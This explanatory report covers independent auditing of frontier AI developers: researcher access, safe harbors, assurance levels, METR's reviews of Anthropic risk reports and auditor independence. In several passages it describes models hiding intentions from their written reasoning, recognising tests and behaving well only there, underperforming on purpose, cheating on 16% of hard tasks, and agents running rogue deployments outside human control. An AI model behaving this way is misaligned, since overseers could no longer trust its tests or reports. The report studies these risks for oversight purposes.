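Cost is another problem. Asking 1,000 questions 3,000 times each would cost $30,000 at a hypothetical price of one cent per answer. Some companies offer free credits or special access, but they choose who gets them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and some applicants to access programs never heard back.

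Developers can also change or withdraw a model during a study. If a researcher gets different results in March and June, she may not be able to tell whether the model changed or her first result was a fluke. She can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights, since her copy stays the same and nobody can ban her from it. This helps explain why so much research used Meta's Llama models, but findings about them may not apply to the leading closed models. If a company uses a model only internally, academics can't study it unless the company gives them access.

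### Safe harbors and reports of flaws

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue them for research that followed its published rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and it would let them appeal a suspension and restore access if the suspension was a mistake. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

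Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, the company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, because it could otherwise withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues also wanted governments to offer some protection, because a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges.

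About 350 researchers signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming, according to the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. Stanford HAI noted that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. After reading a draft of the study, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research and kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith.

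In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI systems, modeled on the one for software security. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form, so that a company could reproduce it and judge how urgent it was. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of harms, not only security holes, and protect the people who sent them. A shared center would pass reports to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, so telling only that company would leave the rest exposed.

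In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to waive some restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if someone else sues them, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls.

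CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no frontier developer that had signed up for the framework, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control through their own programs. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks people who find security flaws to coordinate with it before publishing, though it says it supports their right to publish. Delaying publication gives the company time to fix the flaw, but researchers need to know when the delay will end.

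### Running approved tests without taking the model

With structured access, a researcher studies a model through a system that the developer or another trusted body controls. She might submit a test, which the controller checks and runs on the model, and receive only the results. The weights never leave the company's servers. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when the system allows almost any white-box test but prevents copying.

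It is hard to write code for a model that you can't see. One solution is to give the researcher a mock model and mock data that she can examine freely. Once her test works on those, she submits it to be run on the real ones.

The controller has to check the results carefully, because some of them could reveal the weights. Suppose one small part of a network multiplies two inputs by secret weights and adds the products. If inputs of 1 and 1 give 5, and inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, the weights must be 2 and 3. A real model has far more weights, but someone who saw enough of these intermediate results could recover part of it in the same way. A developer could also use this danger as an excuse to reject an awkward test, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over rejected tests.

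Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit. The software used secure areas on Nvidia chips to keep the model hidden from the testers and the tests hidden from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so it is not yet known how well the method works on a frontier model.

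Social media research has a more established precedent. Meta has let the University of Michigan act as the intermediary for researchers who want to study its users' data. Longpre and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, but warn that companies might choose only a few partners and exclude their critics.

### A legal right of access in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask the company directly for data that is already public. For internal data, a national regulator must first confirm that they are independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure, and studying a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, children or public health. The company can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken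 its security, but it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

The route to internal data opened in late October 2025. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One team asked for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, as it described in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator rejected the request almost four months later because it failed five of seven requirements. Among other things, the team had not proved its independence, shown that it could protect the data or justified the period it wanted to study. A better application might have succeeded, since TikTok's secrets were not the obstacle in this case.

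The right to public data has been in force for longer. The Weizenbaum Institute in Germany found that in the first year some platforms stalled requests or supplied poor data. The Commission has since fined X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, so companies now have a financial reason to comply.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then ask, for example, how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites before an election. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, has already requested internal data from Google on how often people read its AI summaries without visiting the source websites.

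It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new right covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations never involve a web search. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function because it is a related system. Even if they are right, a researcher would struggle to get access to a model that OpenAI uses only internally, because the law deals with risks from services offered to the public. The law's most useful feature for AI is that a regulator, rather than the company, decides who gets access.

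### Stolen weights and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A company can't recall stolen model weights, and the thief could copy them without limit and retrain the model to remove its refusals. This would harm the public as well as the company. Detailed knowledge of the safeguards could also help an attacker, and testers who use a version without safeguards could misuse it even if they never saw the weights.

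Every extra person with access adds some risk of a leak. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year, 50 outsiders would add a risk of about 5% a year. The real chance is unknown, and a foreign intelligence service might target an academic whose computer was less secure than the company's.

Trade secrets are valuable too, because a rival that learned how a developer trained its model might save months of expensive experiments. Even an honest auditor could accidentally pass on some of this, especially one who worked for several developers. Privacy law may also prevent a company from sharing its training data, and export controls may prevent it from showing some information to foreign researchers.

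In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading developers, accepts that some outside testers need extensive use of a model. But it wants developers to share only the minimum information necessary and to protect weights and training data. Testers would first have to show that they could keep information secure, and the group warns that few organizations can do this kind of work. These positions are reasonable, but if the developer alone decides what information is necessary, it can also use the minimum-information rule to avoid criticism.

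Other industries let outsiders in and manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors read confidential accounts under agreements that make them liable for leaks. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may study the seller's secrets in a closed room or on a restricted computer system. Its members report their conclusions to the buyer but take no part in decisions where the secrets would give the buyer an unfair advantage.

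An AI developer could do the same. Researchers could work in its offices, on company computers with no internet connection and no way to copy files. Two or three biologists with security clearance could read the most dangerous material, while the rest of the team saw only their conclusions. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could make the risk of a leak from auditors about as low as the risk from employees. Many employees already have access to valuable secrets, and rival companies regularly try to hire them.

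These methods have drawbacks. An academic may not be able to spend three months in a company's office, and a small team might miss something that a hundred independent researchers would have found. Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without new legal rules, a developer could enforce confidentiality as effectively on outsiders as on its own staff. A confidentiality agreement could stop researchers from publishing a danger they had discovered, unless it guaranteed their right to report their conclusions.

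Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the gray-box and white-box tests, partly because these involve such sensitive information, and that private evaluators run most black-box tests under public oversight. This would limit how many people could leak secrets, but independent academics would still have only black-box access.

The security argument is strongest against letting many people copy the weights or use a model without safeguards, and much weaker against showing a few reviewers the records of a release decision. Those reviewers would need test results and internal messages, which they could read in the company's office without access to the model.

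## What an independent audit can establish

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outside experts use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. A biologist who questions a public chatbot isn't auditing it, and neither is someone who compares a system card with the company's safety framework, because neither has that access.

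An audit's standards can come from the law, good industry practice or the company's own policies. A company that has promised very little can easily pass an audit against its own policies, so auditors need other standards too. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, unintended model behavior, theft of weights or data, and harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. METR's published reviews have concentrated on models acting against their developer's wishes and on AI speeding up AI research, so they would be of little use to a parent worried about a child's dependence on a chatbot.

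### Why auditors examine the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge how dangerous the company's work is, by treating one part as the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. Suppose auditors spend a month testing a public chatbot and find it well guarded, while the company's engineers are using a more capable, unreleased model that can run code on internal computers. The auditors are right about the chatbot but have learned little about the company's most dangerous system. Developers do have such models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased one called "Model 2".

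"Configuration drift" occurs when the software around a model changes but the model itself doesn't, so an earlier audit may no longer describe the product. For example, auditors might test a chatbot that can't browse the web and has a strict filter on chemistry questions. Three weeks later, the company might let it browse and loosen the filter because students complain that it blocks their homework.

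Parts that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. A chatbot may refuse to plan a fraud but help with each step if someone asks in separate conversations without mentioning the purpose. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk if the company surrounds it with strong controls. An auditor who tests only the model could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

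The last error is for auditors to judge a company's security by its public service alone. A company may protect that service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring while leaving a copy of the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who took that copy could run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

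Auditors would examine an AI company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps auditors judge its documents. For example, a safety assessment deserves less trust if the person who wrote it would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit and a three-year audit could reach the same conclusion, but readers should not trust them equally. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors accept much of what the company tells them at the lower levels and check more of it themselves as the level rises.

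| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with its written reasoning and the option of turning off some filters; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some attacks on the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Anything the company conceals; gaps between documents and practice | Possible now |
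| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to the main systems, with all safeguards removable; decision records, samples of logs, past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for deliberate underperformance, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skillful fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any record and any relevant employee | Continuous monitoring, accounting for computing power, reviewing major decisions as managers make them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
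| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including surprise inspections | Tamper-evident logs, physical checks on chips, rewards for whistleblowers | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Suppose a company reports that its model failed all 50 tasks in a hacking test. An auditor at AAL-1 would read the report and give the model some hacking tasks of her own. At AAL-2, she would also rerun some of the 50 tasks and search the logs for a better result the company had left out. An AAL-3 auditor would already have been monitoring the company when it ran the test, and would check its computing records for a stronger model the company had not tested. An AAL-4 auditor would allow for the company having faked those records, and would inspect the hardware.

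At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but can't rule out determined deception. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

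An audit's assurance level (AAL) describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, so they could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain.

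### METR's first review of a risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the danger that Anthropic's models would act on their own, against the company's wishes, in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low, though not fully negligible, for the company's models as of summer 2025. METR received a draft on August 20 and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on October 28. The models in question, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were already on sale, so the review could not affect the decision to release them.

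A small METR team read the full report, a draft review by another group inside Anthropic, sample data from the company's tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that the model had not underperformed on purpose during training. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

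METR's questions uncovered a mistake. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. A model penalized in training for writing down such intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who had read only the public report could hardly have known to ask about this.

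METR had to take other information on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. An early draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report, the final review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. Anthropic removed a few technical details from the public report and marked each gap, and METR judged these cuts fair. Anthropic also had the right to check the review for confidential information, but it changed nothing.

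METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might hide bad intentions and recognize tests almost instinctively, without writing any of this down. METR thought this unlikely and was also reassured by the model's limited abilities. Brundage and colleagues consider the review one of the first AAL-1 audits.

### From one report to four companies

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and a March 3 revision, and published its conclusions on March 12. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They again accepted the overall conclusion. Their main objection was that the model might have behaved well in some tests because it recognized them as tests.

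One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of its work. Few outside checks have tested a company's controls so directly.

METR's May 8 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own employees, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few participants and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also had reason to distrust such surveys. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

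METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. If it had relied only on the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. An audit can therefore show that a company was right about the risk without having good grounds for saying so, which is useful to know because the company may be wrong next time.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, followed later in May. It covered "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company keep running without permission and outside human control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence, and METR gave each company a private report. When it announced the study, METR wrote that the companies could decide which confidential evidence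 it published but had no editorial control.

METR concluded that agents in use between February 16 and March 16 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that METR left out subtler ways in which AI could weaken human control. METR said it had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

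### More access, less published evidence

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misaligned models pursue aims that their developer didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only the company's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or blocked it, but removed nothing.

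Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

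When auditors agree that a model is safe, their reason matters as much as their agreement. Strong controls may also keep a more capable successor safe, but the argument that a model can't do much damage gets weaker as its capabilities improve.

METR had much better access for a study it published on November 5. A small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team saw performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and fell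 to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Readers can also easily miss the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning the qualification about well-defined tasks.

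The team could still compare what Anthropic said in public and in private. In its public risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement may have been literally true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

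In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Reviews can also help before the reviewers have reached any conclusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting records for METR in August, the company found a security incident that its own search had missed.

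In mid-October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff office space, company computers and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis. An arrangement like this could eventually support an audit at AAL-2 or above, if it lasts and the company lets the team examine whatever they consider important.

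### Tests by governments and rivals

Government institutes usually test a model before release, when the results can still change the product. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for skills in biology, hacking and software development. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best of the earlier models solved 35%. The institutes had limited time, and warned that their findings were preliminary and didn't show that either model was safe.

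Governments prompt developers to fix problems and may know about classified threats that private auditors don't. But their tests mostly cover the model, and rarely cover how a company makes decisions or whether it follows its own policies.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse, while o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure, which reduced its errors but made it less useful.

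The two companies had the skills to find each other's mistakes and a commercial reason to look for them. They also had a reason to be lenient, since each was about to publish results on the other. Neither examined the other's internal records or interviewed its managers.

Brundage and colleagues have rated only METR's first review. Comparing the others with the scale gives roughly these positions:

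| Review | What the reviewers could see | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Full report, internal evidence, checklist answers, one interview | AAL-1 |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Passages cut from the report, answers to questions | AAL-1 |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | The report and some non-public material | Low AAL-1 |
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning, non-public evidence | AAL-1 |
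| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Below AAL-1 |
| METR on the pace of research, November 2026 | Extensive company data, about 15 interviews | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2, on one question |
| Government tests before release | Unreleased models, sometimes with deeper access | The technical part of AAL-1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on each other, 2025 | Released models with fewer safeguards | Below AAL-1 |

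None of these reviews clearly reaches AAL-2, the level that Brundage and colleagues hoped would be feasible by mid-2026. A single level also leaves out much about a review. The October 2026 reviewers had some of the poorest access and made some of the sharpest criticisms, while the November team saw far more but could publish little of its best evidence. Greater access may make auditors more confident, but the public's confidence then depends more on whether it trusts them.

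### What a clean result means

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 AI systems, and 20% of them have a serious fault. The auditors catch 60% of the 200 faulty systems and wrongly flag 10% of the 800 sound ones, so they clear 80 faulty systems and 720 sound ones. Of the 800 systems they clear, 10% have a serious fault.

The same calculation works for any audit. If *f* is the share of systems with a fault, *c* the share of faults that auditors catch and *w* the share of sound systems that they wrongly flag, the chance that a cleared system is faulty is:

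*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*)]

With the invented numbers, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 10%. A favorable result halves the chance of a fault, which is valuable, but one cleared system in ten is still faulty. An unfavorable result isn't conclusive either. The auditors flag 120 faulty systems and 80 sound ones, so 40% of their warnings are false alarms.

The share of cleared systems that are faulty depends heavily on how many faulty systems the auditors catch. If they caught 95%, only about 1.4% of cleared systems would be faulty. If they caught 20%, the figure would be about 18%, hardly better than with no audit. Nobody knows the catch rate for frontier AI, because nobody has a reliable list of faulty models to check the auditors' verdicts against.

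Researchers can make such a list by deliberately training models with hidden flaws and asking auditors to find them. Anthropic has run trials like this, and its auditors succeeded. But METR pointed out that the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

Audits are still voluntary almost everywhere, although Illinois has passed a law that requires them. If careful companies are more likely to volunteer, even many clean results may be very weak evidence about the companies that don't.

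### Immature tests

Auditors who use poor tests can't catch many faults. A test can be poor because its questions have leaked or because it measures the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues also point out that the results of attacks on safeguards depend on the attackers' skill.

Many tests have also become too easy to measure the full ability of current models. When a model solves nearly every task, the test establishes only a minimum for what it can do. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. By early 2026, leading agents had also reached the ceiling of METR's main measure, at tasks that would take a person more than two days. In *MirrorCode*, a newer test that METR made with Epoch AI, agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. They can already complete tasks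 that would take people weeks, according to METR (2026).

Harder tests take longer to write, and someone has to confirm that the tasks are possible and the scoring is right. Scoring can be difficult because agents sometimes cheat, such as by finding the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove. *AI Safety Assessment* reports that in METR's study of four companies, 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. A tester who counted these successes would overstate the agent's skill, but one who ignored them might miss a sign of how it behaves when nobody is watching.

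A model may score low only because the testers didn't try hard enough. METR thought Opus 4 might have reliably completed hour-long programming tasks if someone had run it 1,000 times on each and taken the most common answer. METR didn't consider this dangerous in that case, because the method was expensive and the tasks were still too easy to matter. But cheaper computing would make the method available to more people.

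### Models that recognize tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests. The software turned on the full pollution controls during a test, but on the road the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory equipment worked properly, and researchers exposed the problem only by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

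An AI model might behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed it to. Tests often have recognizable features, such as simplified files, invented company names and a suspiciously easy opportunity to misbehave. A model trained on many similar exercises could learn that good behavior earns a reward in such settings. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, and testers can take this into account. METR worried that Opus 4 might have learned to recognize tests without any written reasoning, in which case testers couldn't detect this by reading what the model wrote.

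Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. That possibility weakens evidence about how a model tends to behave more than evidence about what it can do. If a model writes a working cyberattack, it has the ability, whether or not it suspected a test. If it refuses, it may lack the skill, have good values, or have recognized the test.

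Repeating the audit doesn't necessarily help. In the example with 1,000 systems, suppose a second team also catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound systems. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, only 4.7% of the systems that both teams cleared would be faulty. But if a faulty system passed the first audit because it recognized the test, it would probably pass a similar one the same way, and the share of faulty systems among those cleared would stay closer to the 10% that remained after one audit.

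Auditors can make tests more realistic, examine the model's internal activity, or study records of its ordinary use. METR recommended directly measuring how well a model can tell a test from real work, including after extra training to improve this ability. If the model still could not tell them apart after that training, its good behavior in tests would be more convincing. All of these methods require the company's help, and studying records of ordinary use also requires protecting customers' privacy.

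### Systems that change after the audit

A three-month delay in publishing an audit matters more in AI than in a slower industry, because companies may release new models in the meantime. METR's study of four companies covered agents in use up to March 16, 2026, and METR published it about two months later. Anthropic's August report covered models as of July 15, and METR's reviews of it appeared in October and November. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report didn't cover.

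The risk of a serious fault can grow as a system is updated after an audit. Suppose a system has passed the audit in the earlier example and so has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If each later update has a 2% chance of introducing a new one, and nobody fixes any of them, the chance of a fault after ten updates is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 26%. That is higher than the 20% chance before the audit, though the company might still be advertising the clean result.

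Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that one of the filters the company relies on to block dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap for eleven months. An auditor who tested the filter elsewhere in the system could have correctly reported that it worked there.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. Auditors might review management and security once or twice a year, examine major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the public product continuously. They would also state the conditions under which their conclusion holds, such as a specific model version, tools and filters. If the company changed any of these, the conclusion would no longer apply until someone had checked the new arrangement.

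The conditions under which a clean result remains valid would be difficult to write. If they covered every setting, a company that adjusts its filters weekly would lose its clean result within a week. Looser conditions would let the result stand longer, but auditors would have to predict which changes are harmless, and even a small change can make a system dangerous.

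## Who pays, chooses and supervises the auditor

An auditor who decides that a new filter has invalidated a clean result may delay a product launch. She is more likely to say so if the company can't punish her for it. Many people judge an auditor's independence by who pays her, but a company can influence her in at least six ways:

- Money: does her income depend on the company, or on what she finds?
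- Selection: who picks her, and can the company replace her with someone more lenient?
- Scope: who decides which models, records and risks she examines?
- Publication: can the company block, delay or cut her report?
- Staff movement: has she worked for the company, or does she hope to?
- Continued access: can the company shut her out next time if it dislikes her findings?

Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays. Suppose each auditor catches 60% of serious faults, so a company with a faulty system has a 40% chance of passing an audit. If the company can quietly try three auditors whose mistakes are unrelated and publish only the best result, its chance of passing at least one audit rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³). Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

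### The terms that three organizations accept

METR has the strictest funding rules. It takes nothing from AI companies except free use of their models, and it refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so no developer can threaten its budget.

Developers still control METR's access to their systems. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report could not veto publication. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the study without a public announcement. If a fifth company had joined, seen poor results and left, readers would not have known. METR also mentioned a company's cuts to confidential details only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

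METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the study's design and some of its judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR also competes directly with developers for talent, hiring people who might otherwise work for them.

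Apollo Research generally asks its clients for the market rate, because it thinks evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in older industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and any other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules remove the most direct incentives to favor a client, but the client can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

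In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) also described a separate team that would build safety products, starting with software to monitor AI agents. If a developer bought that software, Apollo might one day have to evaluate a safeguard it had sold. Apollo says it has adopted new governance rules to protect its mission.

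AVERI accepts donations from employees of frontier developers, which METR refuses. Brundage lists several current and former employees among its donors, but no current executives, and no donor provides most of its funding. Five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models. This matters less than it would for METR, because AVERI mainly designs and promotes audits. Its other funders include Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organizations, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance startup. Both could benefit if audits became common.

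An outside evaluator can be fairly independent in what it tests while depending on the company for everything else. In a pilot involving Google DeepMind, the evaluator kept its test questions hidden from Google, so Google could not prepare its model for them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot still needed Google's agreement.

These arrangements cover only a small part of the testing that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them themselves. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. More of these groups may have received such money, since the paper could count only disclosed funding.

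### When the audited company pays

An auditor with five clients who pay equal fees would lose 20% of her income if one left. With 500 such clients, she would lose only 0.2%, and could offend any of them with little financial risk. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so an auditor who specialized in it would depend heavily on each client.

The auditor also has a reputation to protect. Suppose an honest report of a fault would certainly lose her the client, while a lenient report would lose her every client if anyone exposed it. If she has *N* clients who pay equal fees, and the chance of exposure is *q*, an honest report costs her one fee and a lenient one costs *q* × *N* fees on average. If she cared only about money, she would be lenient whenever *q* was below 1/*N*. With 500 clients, a 0.2% chance of exposure would be enough to keep her honest. With five, the chance would have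 to be 20%, and a hidden fault in an AI model might well be less likely than that to come to light.

An auditor can approve misleading accounts even when it depends little on the client for revenue. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, got less than 1% of its revenue from the energy company Enron. Yet it approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships, some of them run by Enron's own finance chief. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen lost nearly all its clients after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by shredding documents, a verdict the Supreme Court later overturned.

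Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. The partner in charge, at Andersen's Houston office, worked almost entirely for Enron. In early 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. When one of the firm's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the work. Several of Enron's senior finance staff had worked for Andersen.

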